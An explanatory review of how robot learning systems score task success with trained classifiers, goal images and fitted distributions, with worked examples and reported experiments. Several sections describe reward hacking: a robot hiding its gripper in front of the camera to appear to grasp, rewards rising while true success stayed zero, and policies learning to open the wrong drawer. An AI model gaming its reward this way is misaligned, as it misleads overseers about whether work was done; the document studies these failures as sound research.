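| Picking up and plugging in a USB connector | one at the side | 96% |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | two on the wrists | 97% |
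| Fitting the side panels of a shelf | two at the side | 97% |
| Fitting the top panel of a shelf | three at the side | 95% |
| Fitting a car dashboard | two on the wrists, one at the side | 98% |
| Handing over an object | one at the side | 99% |
| Threading a timing belt | two at the side | 96% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | one on the wrist | 97% |

Despite the remaining errors, the policies succeeded in every test trial. In another task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person judged each attempt instead. For grasping tasks, the reward also included a small penalty for operating the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.

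These accuracies are hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of test images and combine two kinds of error. If the test images had five failures for every success, a classifier that always reported failure would be right 83% of the time. At 97% accuracy, the errors could all be false positives, on 3.6% of the failure images, or all false negatives, on 18% of the success images. The difference matters because the robot consults the classifier at every step. If false positives occurred at random in 3.6% of failed states, 97% of all 100-step attempts would contain at least one, and a policy could earn its reward without inserting anything. Since the policies did learn the tasks, most errors were probably false negatives or occurred just before completion, when even a person might be unsure of the label.

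Other groups have used this method with small changes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *HACTS*, built a control device for less than $300 whose joints follow the robot's, so that a person can take over smoothly. They tested it by training an arm to close a rubbish bin placed at random positions and angles. The classifier used a front camera and a wrist camera, and learned from 200 images of success and about 1,000 of failure. Each attempt ended after 200 steps or when the classifier's output exceeded 0.85. They describe this output as a logit. If it is one, the threshold corresponds to a probability of only 0.70. A policy that had learned from 20 demonstrations closed the bin in 5 of 10 trials, and after 45 minutes of practice it did so in 8 of 10. This difference could easily be due to chance. The reported average length of an attempt also fell, from 32 steps to 19. These averages probably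 cover only successful attempts, because five failures of 200 steps each would have raised the first one to at least 100.

*PAKT* (September 2026) uses more data, with about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task. The failures include hard negatives, which the researchers collected deliberately because they look much like success: parts pushed in only partway, parts seated unevenly, and memory modules touching the wrong slot. The feature extractor is again a ResNet-10, which stays frozen during classifier training, and the whole classifier is frozen during reinforcement learning. The final policies succeeded in 100% of trials for inserting a peg, 98% for a memory module, and 99% each for two steps in assembling a data-centre tray. The memory-module figure is an average over five training runs, while the others come from one run each.

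The same researchers also trained policies with HIL-SERL's original controller and 3D mouse. These policies succeeded 88% of the time on the memory module and 85% on one of the tray steps, although the reward was computed in the same way. Switching to *PAKT*'s controller while keeping the mouse raised these figures to 99% and 98%. A policy's success rate is therefore only limited evidence about its classifier, because the rest of the system can easily change that rate by ten percentage points.

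RLinf offers two ways to collect a smaller dataset. In the first, a person presses one key for success and another for failure until there are 50 success frames and 150 failure frames. In the second, a program labels the frames according to whether the gripper has reached a preset position. The second saves work, but the classifier may learn only to recognise the position of the arm. It could then classify a frame as a success even if the gripper arrived without the object.

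### Why a frozen classifier can be enough

In 2019, Singh and colleagues wrote that a classifier trained in advance is safe from exploitation only if its examples of failure cover the entire state space. A few thousand images cannot cover that space, but the later robots still learned their tasks, most likely because they could reach only a small part of it.

The setting is narrow in HIL-SERL's memory-insertion task, for example. Each attempt starts with the module already in the gripper and lasts at most ten seconds. The gripper's starting position varies by 4 centimetres and its angle by 6 degrees. The software also confines the gripper to a box around the workspace. This limit was meant for safety, but it also prevents many of the strange views that might fool the classifier.

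Images of success also vary unusually little. Side cameras stay in one place, and cropping removes most of the background. Wrist cameras move with the arm, but when the gripper holds a fully inserted module, the module and the slot appear in nearly the same part of the image wherever the motherboard is. A classifier for mugs in any kitchen would face far more variation. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments did not test them separately, for example by moving a camera after training the classifier.

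The comparison with and without demonstrations and corrections shows that human help was essential for learning most of the tasks. Luo and colleagues also mapped the positions that the gripper visited during memory insertion. As training progressed, these formed a funnel from the starting area to the slot, concentrated around the demonstrations and corrections. The people who gave this help had recorded the classifier's training images by steering the robot in much the same way, so the policy probably spent most of its time in states that the classifier could judge. But the experiments measured how often the policies succeeded and did not count the classifier's errors with and without corrections. Human help may have kept the policies from exploiting those errors, or it may only have made the first rewards easier to find.

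The evidence that hard negatives help comes from experience. *PAKT* states that they reduce false positives and make the reward considerably more reliable, but includes no training run without them. HIL-SERL's walkthrough similarly recommends collecting two to three times as many failures as successes, including insertions in the wrong place, modules only halfway in and modules held right next to the slot. Someone who has watched a few attempts can list such near misses in advance because insertions go wrong in a limited number of ways, but the list would be much longer for draping a cloth over a box.

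The walkthrough also uses the demonstrations to test the classifier. If an attempt ends with a reward while the module is still in the air, the person should record more images of modules in the air, label them as failures and train the classifier again. The developers strongly prefer this to raising the threshold, and suggest adding a camera if the existing views do not show the difference between success and failure. RLinf has a separate check in which a person steers the robot while the screen shows the classifier's probability of success at every step. Both methods find errors only in states that a person thinks to visit. If the policy later reaches another state that the frozen classifier mistakes for success, the classifier will reward it every time until someone notices.

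## What several examples convey that one image does not

A single goal image does not show that the mug's position matters and the arm's does not. If a person takes five photographs of the mug on its coaster and moves the arm between them, only the arm's position changes. A learning algorithm can use this pattern to estimate which parts of the scene matter. An embedding with only two numbers, the positions of the mug and the arm, is enough to show how.

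Suppose the mug is on the coaster when its coordinate is 1, and the arm happened to be at 2 when the person took the goal image. The goal embedding is then (1, 2). In one outcome, the robot puts the mug on the coaster and its arm stops at −2. The squared distance to the goal is (1 − 1)² + (−2 − 2)² = 16. In another outcome, the mug is still off the coaster at 0, but the arm is at 2. The squared distance is only 1, so a planner that minimises it will choose the failure.

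Now suppose the person supplies five success examples, with the mug at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 and the arm at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Their average is (1, 0). The variance, which is the average squared deviation from that average, is 0.004 for the mug and 2 for the arm. Dividing each squared difference by the variance of its coordinate gives the weighted distance

D² = (mug − 1)² / 0.004 + arm² / 2.

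| Outcome | Mug | Arm | Squared distance to the goal image | Weighted squared distance D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, arm elsewhere | 1 | −2 | 16 | 2 |
| Failure, arm as in the goal image | 0 | 2 | 1 | 252 |

The weighted distance ranks the two outcomes correctly by a wide margin. An arm 2 units from the average adds little to the distance because the arm's position varied that much among the successes. A mug 1 unit from the average adds much more because it is almost 16 standard deviations away.

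Dividing by variances gave worse results than the plain distance in RIG, but those variances measured how certain the encoder was about a single image. The variances here measure how much successes differ from one another, which cannot be measured from a single image.

### From a weighted distance to a classifier

This weighted distance is closely related to a success classifier. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the ideal logit of a classifier is ln(p₊(s) / p₋(s)), where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of successes and failures. Suppose that each coordinate i of the successes follows its own bell curve with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and that the failures are spread evenly, so that p₋ has the same value c everywhere. Inserting the formula for the bell curve gives

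f(s) = b − ½ Σᵢ (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²,

where b = −½ Σᵢ ln(2πσᵢ²) − ln c does not depend on the state. The sum is D², so the classifier and the weighted distance rank all states in the same order.

If the failures cover mug positions from −3 to 3 and arm positions from −5 to 5, then c is 1/60 and b is 4.67. The success with the arm at −2 gets a logit of 3.67 and a probability of 0.975, while the failure gets a logit of about −121 and a probability of practically zero. With the arm at 0, the probability stays above 0.5 as long as the mug is within 0.19 of its correct position.

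A single example g has no spread, so a method that uses only one has to assume the variances. If it assumes the same variance σ² for every coordinate, the logit becomes

f(s) = b − ‖s − g‖² / (2σ²),

which ranks states by the plain goal distance. A goal distance is therefore equivalent to a classifier built from one success, on the assumption that every coordinate matters equally. More examples allow the method to replace this assumption with an estimate.

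The two rewards still differ near the goal. With log p as the reward, the robot receives −0.025 in the success with the arm at −2 and −0.009 in a state at the average, so moving its arm to the average position gains only about 0.016. With −D², the same movement gains 2.

A neural network does not require the data to follow bell curves and can learn boundaries of almost any shape. This flexibility is also a weakness when examples are few, because a network trained on five successes may not learn to ignore the arm.

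### Taking the nearest of several goal images

The robot can also use several goal images without training a classifier, by computing the distance to each and keeping the smallest. This works in the example with two coordinates, where the success at (1, −2) matches one of the five examples and scores 0, while the failure at (0, 2) scores 1.

Scoring by squared distance to the nearest example fails when there are many nuisances. A Sawyer arm has seven joints and a gripper, and the shadows and surrounding objects vary as well. Suppose there are ten independent nuisance coordinates, each with a variance of 2. The squared distance between two successes then averages 4 per coordinate, or 40 in total. A failure that copies all ten nuisances from one of the examples but misplaces the mug by 1 is at a squared distance of only 1 from that example. A planner can easily find such failures if the nuisances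 are mostly the positions of the joints it controls.

Taking the nearest of five examples does not lower the score of a new success enough. The squared distance to the nearest example is above 20 in more than half of cases and below 1 in about one case in a million. A person would have to supply around four million examples before we could expect one to be within a distance of 1 of a typical new success. With the correct variances as weights, a new success scores about 11 on average, 1 for each coordinate, while the failure scores about 260.

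*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless proposes a reward of this type for industrial robots, because it needs no new model. The robot uses its policy's existing encoder to embed the final images from successful demonstrations, and stores the embeddings. It then computes the average squared distance d from a new outcome to the k nearest stored embeddings and gives a reward of e^(−d/τ), where τ controls how quickly the reward falls as d grows. The researchers plan to compare a single reference image with a bank of them, and to test near misses such as an object held above its container. They aim to accept at least 90% of successes and at most 2% of failures, but have not yet reported results for the reward.

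### A comparison with the same five images

Xie and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2018 by giving three methods the same five success images. Two of the methods used the distance to the nearest of the five, one measuring it in pixels and the other in the latent space of an autoencoder. The third was a classifier.

Five images are too few to train an image classifier from scratch, so Xie and colleagues used meta-learning, which means training on many tasks in order to learn new ones quickly. The algorithm starts from shared network weights θ. It takes five success images from one training task and makes a small adjustment,

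θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ),

where L is the cross-entropy on those five images, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest and α is the step size. The algorithm then checks the adjusted classifier on other successes and failures from the same task, and changes θ so that the adjustment would have worked better. After many rounds over many tasks, θ is a starting point from which five successes and a single step produce a usable classifier.

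For the real-robot experiments, the researchers photographed pairs of objects in many relative positions. Each of the 122 training tasks was one relation, such as the first object being to the left of the second. Each task had about 25 images of success and 45 of failure. The researchers put the arm in a random position in every picture and added unrelated objects to about a third of them. A classifier that relied on the arm's position would have scored badly on every task, so training moved θ away from such solutions.

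The researchers also ran two experiments in simulation, each with its own training tasks. In one, a gripper had to bend a string of pearls into a given shape. They lined up the centres of the actual and intended shapes and measured the average distance between matching pearls. In the other, an agent had to approach a particular object in a 3D room, and people judged 45 trials per method.

| Test | Classifier | Pixel distance | Autoencoder distance |
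|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, median error | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Navigation, success rate | 77.8% | 33.0% | 44.0% |

A reward computed from the true positions of the pearls reached a median error of 0.16, so the classifier closed most of the gap. The rope test also favoured a scorer that ignores where the rope lies on the table. The classifier had learned to do this from training tasks that varied the rope's position and colour, whereas a pixel distance cannot learn it from five pictures.

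On the real robot, Xie and colleagues tested 20 arrangements of objects that were not in the training data. They give the success rates only in a bar chart, and report that the distances "struggle to infer the goal of the task". In the examples they show, planners using either distance moved the arm to match its position in a success image and ignored the objects. The classifier performed substantially better, although unfamiliar objects in the background often caused it to make errors. When the task was a single arrangement, about half of the failures with the classifier came from the planner or its video predictions. The researchers conclude that the planner could have completed at least 85% of these tasks with a suitable score.

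Both methods received the same number of images for each new task, but the classifier had more information. It had already been trained on thousands of labelled images of related tasks, while the autoencoder had seen the same images without labels. Much of what the classifier learned about ignoring the arm therefore came from the other tasks. The experiment shows that five examples can be enough for a classifier with this earlier training, but not how much the five examples contributed by themselves.

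The autoencoder is also small and dated. A current encoder would probably do better, but perhaps not well enough. When Sakib and colleagues tested goal distances in 2026, a misplaced robot hand still added several times as much to the distance as a misplaced object did.

### Newer evidence

No newer experiment appears to compare a success classifier with a goal distance based on a current encoder on the same tasks, giving both the same few images. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes RoboReward, a family of reward models trained on robot videos that include failures and partial successes. These models outperformed larger general-purpose models on short tasks, which supports the idea of learning about failure from many tasks at once, but that comparison did not include goal distances.

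Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) combine a distance reward with a success classifier in *GORDON*. Their simulated robot had to open a box and put two shoes in it. From 25 demonstration videos, they trained an encoder that represents the objects and their positions but leaves out the robot. The basic reward is the negative distance to the average embedding of the demonstrations' final frames. They also trained a classifier on the encoder's embeddings, using the last 3% of each demonstration as successes and the earlier frames as failures. The robot receives a bonus when the classifier's output passes a threshold.

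The researchers split the task into three stages, each with its own reward and policy. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Reward | Open the box | Place the first shoe | Place the second shoe | All three in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 86.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Distance plus a bonus from the simulator's success check | 100.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 58.0 |
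| Distance plus the classifier's bonus | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 81.5 |

The distance used 25 end states and ignored the arm, both advantages over an ordinary goal image, but it still failed at placing the shoes. Protopapa and colleagues explain that several states can be close to the goal in the latent space without meeting the condition for success. The frames just before completion gave the classifier examples of such states.

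The results do not show that a classifier can replace the distance. The researchers did not test the classifier's bonus alone, and the simulator's bonus failed on the second shoe when used without the distance. The difference between the two bonuses may be due to chance, because results with the simulator's bonus varied widely between runs. The object positions also came from the simulator, so the experiment avoids much of the difficulty of working from images.

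### Goals with more than one solution

Some tasks have several separate solutions. Singh and colleagues had a robot put a book into either of two empty slots on a shelf, starting from different positions. Their 80 success examples included the book in each slot. The trained policy usually chose the nearer slot, because reaching it sooner earned more reward.

They argue that with a goal image, the robot would have gone to the same slot every time. They did not run this comparison, but the point follows from how a goal distance works. Suppose the slots are at −1 and 1, with a divider at 0, and the goal image shows the book at 1. A book in the other slot has a squared distance of 4, while a book stuck at the divider has a squared distance of 1. The goal distance therefore ranks a failure above a good solution.

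Here, taking the nearest of several goal images does help. With one image of each slot, a book in either slot scores 0 and a book at the divider scores 1. The weighted distance from the average, which worked well for the arm, fails here because the two slots have an average of 0 and a variance of about 1, so a book at the divider gets the best possible score. Averaging the embeddings of the final frames, as Protopapa and colleagues do, would cause the same problem in any task whose solutions form separate groups.

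A mixture of bell curves combines the two ideas. It fits one curve to each group of successes and adds their densities. Away from the boundary between groups, the logarithm of this sum is close to the score from the nearest group, weighted by that group's variances. If the book's position varies by about 0.1 within each slot, a book at the divider is ten standard deviations from both groups. A neural network can learn a similar boundary if the examples include both slots. If all 80 pictures had shown the left slot, nothing in them would have indicated that the right slot also counts as a success.

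### Fitting a distribution to the examples

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, built a method on this idea, as a middle way between a goal image and a classifier. A person supplies 30 to 50 successes and no failures. The algorithm fits a distribution to them and rewards the robot for reaching states with a high log-density. For a single bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the reward is

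r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

apart from a constant. The diagonal of Σ contains the variances, and the other entries record how coordinates vary together. If those other entries are zero, the reward is −½D².

A goal distribution represents a single goal state when it is concentrated at one point, and it ignores a coordinate when it is flat along it. After fitting the distribution, Nasiriany and colleagues set entries of the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹ to zero if their absolute value is below 0.25. A coordinate that varies independently of the others is therefore ignored when its variance exceeds 4.

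The entries off the diagonal make it possible to learn relations. Suppose the coaster's position varies between examples with a variance of 1, and the mug's offset from it has a variance of only 0.01. With averages of zero, the squared distance becomes

D² = coaster² + (mug − coaster)² / 0.01.

D² is 1 if the mug and the coaster are both at 1, and 101 if the coaster is at 1 but the mug is at 0. If we used a separate variance for each position instead, the values would be about 2 and 1. The failure would then get the lower value, because each object would be judged without regard to the other.

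The researchers tested three kinds of distribution in simulation. They used a single bell curve for putting a red block into a box while ignoring three other blocks, and a mixture of four bell curves for moving an object to any of four places. They fitted the third distribution in the latent space of a variational autoencoder trained on 5,000 images, for a task in which the robot had to move its hand to a fixed position despite visual distractions. The resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained with the true reward.

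They also did better in all three tasks than policies trained with VICE, a method whose classifier uses the policy's own states as failures. Nasiriany and colleagues suggest that VICE may have needed more examples, since its developers had used hundreds or thousands. The comparison is therefore evidence for using a fitted distribution when examples are scarce, but it does not show which method is better when there are many. Only the third task used images, and its goal concerned the hand, so there is little evidence about judging objects from images.

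A *DisCo RL* policy takes the parameters of the distribution as input, and one policy can therefore serve many goals, as RIG's policy can with goal images. A second version of the method needs only one final state for each new goal. The researchers first collect 30 to 50 pairs of states for each part of a longer task. One state shows that part completed, and the other shows the final arrangement. They fit a joint bell curve to the pairs. For one coordinate with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂, a new final value g gives a distribution with

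mean μ₁ + (σ₁₂ / σ₂²)(g − μ₂) and variance σ₁² − σ₁₂² / σ₂².

If a block had the same position in both states of every pair, the mean becomes g, the block's position in the new final state, and the variance becomes zero, so the robot must put the block exactly there. If the two positions were unrelated, the covariance is zero and the block may be anywhere in its usual range. The earlier pairs therefore determine which parts of the state matter, and the new final state supplies the desired values.

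### Features that the examples share by accident

A few examples are not enough to estimate many variances. LeWorldModel represents each image with 192 numbers, and a full covariance matrix for them has 18,528 different entries. Five examples vary in at most four directions around their average, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 188 directions, and any deviation in those directions would count as infinitely bad. Even a single variance is hard to estimate. With five draws from a bell curve, the estimate falls between a tenth and 2.2 times the true value in 95% of cases. Any method that learns from so few images must therefore rely on assumptions or on knowledge from other tasks.

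A feature may also be constant across the success pictures by accident. Suppose the person takes them all in the evening, with a lamp on. A method that fits a distribution to the successes alone cannot tell whether the lamp or the mug matters for success, because neither varies. A classifier also learns from failures. If the lamp was on in the failure pictures too, it is equally common in both sets and cancels out of the ratio of densities. If the lamp was off in the failure pictures, it separates the two sets perfectly, and the classifier may learn to detect the lamp instead of the mug. HIL-SERL's procedure largely avoids this problem because successes and failures come from the same attempts, often only seconds apart.

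A success classifier may fail in daylight if all its training images were taken with a lamp on. Its output for a darker or brighter scene depends on how the network generalises, and if the reward is thresholded, a small drop in the output can remove the reward. A distance to one goal image would be more reliable here if the embedding had a separate coordinate for the lamp. If the goal image shows the lamp on and the robot cannot reach the switch, a lamp that is off adds the same amount to the squared distance of every outcome, so the planner's choice stays the same.

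Real embeddings rarely separate lighting and colour from everything else so neatly. Protopapa and colleagues tested XIRL, an earlier method that learns an embedding from the pixels of demonstration videos and rewards closeness to the final frames. They divided the average total reward of successful attempts by that of failed ones. The rewards are negative, so a ratio below 1 means that successes scored better. The ratio was 0.90 with the original colours. It rose to 1.76 when they changed the colours of the scene and the objects, so successes scored worse than failures even though the change was irrelevant to the task. XIRL had learned from 25 demonstrations, but their colours apparently varied too little. The ratio for GORDON's reward, which uses the types and positions of objects, stayed at 0.63.

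A person can prevent some of these errors by giving several examples that vary whatever should not matter, as Xie and colleagues did with the arm. This works only for features the person thinks to vary. Twenty pictures taken from the same position in similar light may show little more about the goal than one.

### When one image is enough

If every object has to be exactly where the goal image shows it, further examples would show almost the same arrangement and add little except that the arm can be elsewhere. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) says that goal images capture physical details that are hard to put into words, but that comparisons with them can be sensitive to changes in viewpoint, appearance and layout.

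Recent general-purpose models can use a goal image without computing a distance. In *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot that had to arrange blocks in a T shape and put pieces of fruit in specified places. Given a text instruction and one picture of the finished layout, it succeeded in all three attempts at each task, taking an average of 15.8 minutes for the blocks and 12.4 minutes for the fruit. The picture specified the objects, their order and their spacing. The model could use its general knowledge to work out which parts of the picture mattered, which a plain distance does not indicate. Six attempts are too few to estimate how reliable the method is.

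Goal images also take less work when the goal changes often. Fifty table layouts require fifty photographs, and a policy like RIG's can use each one without further training. HIL-SERL's procedure takes about five minutes of recording per task, so fifty layouts would take more than four hours to record, and the robot would then need to learn a policy for each. *PAKT* uses a separate classifier for each of its four assembly tasks because success looks different in each. Classifiers that adapt to a new goal from five examples reduce this work, but only after someone has labelled images from many related tasks.

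Another option is to keep the single example and state separately what may vary. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that fixed values are a poor description of most real goals, and lets a person define the permitted variation interactively after one demonstration. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, do this with a query, a list that contains a 1 for every coordinate that counts and a 0 for every other. The distance becomes

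d = Σᵢ qᵢ (sᵢ − gᵢ)² / Σᵢ qᵢ,

where q is the query and g is the goal state. In the example of the mug and the arm, the query (1, 0) gives the success a distance of 0 and the failure a distance of 1. One goal state and one correct query thus achieve what the five examples achieved.

In simulated tasks with cubes, drawers and other objects, policies trained to match the entire goal state succeeded 24.5% of the time, averaged over five learning algorithms. Training with varying queries raised this to 55.0%. Policies trained only for the coordinates in the official success rule reached 60.6%, but they cannot switch to a different rule without retraining. In two mazes where the goal state contained only the position that mattered, all three versions succeeded about 47% of the time. The gain therefore appears to come from removing irrelevant parts of the goal.

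These policies received exact coordinates. In an image, no pixel or embedding entry belongs only to the mug, so Vélez García and colleagues expect a visual version to need separate representations of objects or other meaningful parts of the scene.

Words can serve the same purpose as a query. *PROVE* (2026), a method for checking whether a robot has completed a household task, uses an image generator to edit a photograph of the initial scene into a picture of a plausible result. A second model uses this picture to make a written list of success conditions more precise, for example by adding that an object must be fully inside its container and that the robot must have let go of it. The second model is instructed to treat the picture as only one possible outcome, and not as evidence that the task is complete.

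## How optimisation exploits errors in the reward

Even when the pictures make the goal clear, a classifier trained on them gets some images wrong. Researchers usually estimate its error rate on held-out images, which resemble the training images but weren't used to train it. This estimate can be far too low, because a robot in training visits a different mix of states and training moves it towards whatever the classifier accepts as a success.

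### Rare successes and common failures

Suppose a classifier accepts 95% of successes and 1% of failures. Early in training, a policy may succeed in only 0.1% of the states it visits. Out of 100,000 visited states, the classifier would then accept 95 of the 100 successes and 999 of the 99,900 failures. Only 95 of the 1,094 accepted states, or about 8.7%, are real successes. This percentage depends heavily on how common successes are among the visited states.

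| Successes among the states | Accuracy | Real successes among accepted states |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.0% | 99% |
| 17% (200 successes, 1,000 failures) | 98.3% | 95% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rises down the table while the reward gets worse, because almost all the added states are easy failures.

The harm depends on where the false positives lie. If they are scattered at random, no behaviour earns them reliably. A failed state then brings an average reward of 0.01 and a success 0.95, so the policy still does best by aiming for success. But if the classifier accepts one kind of failure every time, such as a mug beside the coaster with the gripper hiding the gap, the policy can earn full reward by reaching that state. If that state is easier to reach than success, the policy will probably find it first and repeat it. The 1% error rate will then no longer describe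 the states the policy visits, some of which may be unlike any training or test image.

Even random false positives do more damage than random false negatives. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, flipped some of the rewards in a reaching task. The policy still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as more of its failures were rewarded. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports a similar result for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where false positives in a reward for following instructions made performance worse than it was without that reward.

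### The gripper in front of the camera

A well-known visual case dates from 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human judgements. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fits a reward function to these choices by assuming that the person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

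e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)),

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two clips. The agent learns to maximise the fitted reward while the person keeps judging new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes the error to the single camera angle.

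The method set aside 1/e (about 37%) of the comparisons to test each reward model. This test could not have exposed the trick, because people had judged the held-out clips from the same angle, and a model that reproduced their mistakes would have scored well. Collecting new labels during training didn't help either, because the labels were wrong. In the 2019 case of the green object and the red marker, the labels were right but covered too few kinds of failure.

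Many recent systems use a trained model to classify whether a task has succeeded. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to determine whether a simulated arm had assembled a nut. Over five training runs, the reward rose while the true success rate stayed at zero. The model often classified an attempt as successful as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. Checking the arm's actual results would have revealed the error immediately.

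### Success and a wrong behaviour can rise together

Exploitation is harder to notice when the policy also gets better at the task. The best evidence for this comes from two general-purpose reward models, RoboReward and Robometer. Both take a video and a written instruction as input, so a person can use them for a new task without collecting success images.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained their models to rate an attempt's progress from 1 to 5. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction for a different task, or by cutting the video short. In simulation, versions of the model that were more accurate on held-out attempts produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Held-out accuracy therefore helps distinguish good reward models from poor ones, but it is an average and can hide a serious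 error about one kind of failure.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found such an error in RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object. They trained their own model, Robometer, on over a million videos of robots and people, including failed attempts. They paired some videos with the instruction for a different task and trained the model to predict zero progress for them. After 45 minutes of practice on a real arm, a policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's reward and to 55% with RoboReward's.

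Robometer turned out to have the same weakness. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind HIL-SERL, tested Robometer with the instruction "open the middle drawer" on a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer moved more than 20 millimetres further out.

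Each training run started with a diffusion policy that had learned from demonstrations. Such a policy turns random numbers into a short sequence of movements by removing noise in several steps. The policy then made 5,040 attempts, with Robometer's success probability as the reward at the end of each one. Robometer received eight camera frames, while the simulator measured what had really happened. The table gives average changes in percentage points on 512 test attempts per policy.

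| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so the true completion signal may not have changed the wrong-drawer rate. Over eight runs with each reward, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-drawer failures than the completion signal, a difference that would very rarely arise by chance. The success rate alone gave no sign of this problem.

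Jiaxuan Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. In 120 trials each, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on Robometer 24.2%, and those trained on the completion signal 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer rates between Robometer and the completion signal has a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

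Robometer's accuracy gave no warning. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, for which guessing gives 0.5. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-drawer failures. The wrong drawer accounted for just 72 of the 424 failures. Most of the other 352 made little progress, and against these the AUROC was 0.914. The overall figure is the weighted average

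(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

If Robometer had ranked every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76.

Changing only the instruction showed that the scores were wrong because they depended on the kind of action but not properly on which drawer the instruction named. With "pick up the cup", all scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer's training had included videos with the wrong instruction, but Jiaxuan Luo and colleagues argue that it also needs examples of the same action on a different object in the scene.

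### Which outcomes training makes more common

Many learning algorithms limit how far a policy can move in each update. In an idealised version, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. If the initial policy produces outcome i with probability pᵢ, the new policy produces it with probability qᵢ and its score is rᵢ, the quantity to maximise is

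Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ − β Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, and β sets the price of moving. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, so the derivative rᵢ − β(ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) + 1) must be the same for every outcome. Solving for qᵢ gives

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ e^(rᵢ/β).

Each outcome's new share is its old share multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that the shares add up to 1.

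If other failures in the drawer task score 0.1, wrong-drawer failures 0.6 and successes 0.7, then with β = 0.5 their starting shares are multiplied by e^0.2 = 1.22, e^1.2 = 3.32 and e^1.4 = 4.06 respectively. Rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 42% other failures, 23% wrong-drawer failures and 35% successes. The table also includes a smaller β, which means stronger optimisation, and a case in which wrong-drawer failures score higher than successes.

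| Wrong-drawer score | Success score | β | Other failures | Wrong drawer | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | before training | 68.7% | 14.1% | 17.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 42% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0% | 86% | 14% |

Weak optimisation makes an outcome more common if its score is above the average over all attempts, which is about 0.27 in the first case. Wrong-drawer failures and successes both score well above this average, so both become more common and the other failures become rarer, even if the reward ranks successes higher. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring outcome dominates. If that outcome is a wrong-drawer failure, the success rate first rises and then falls below its starting value as optimisation gets stronger.

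*CRITICHACK* also found this second pattern in a version of the task where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to the policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The rule can only reweight behaviour that the initial policy already produces, whereas full training also creates new behaviour. The rule is therefore better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than by how much. For the main drawer experiment, it predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, and the measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. For a second initial policy, it predicted a 4.1-point increase in success, about half the measured 8.4.

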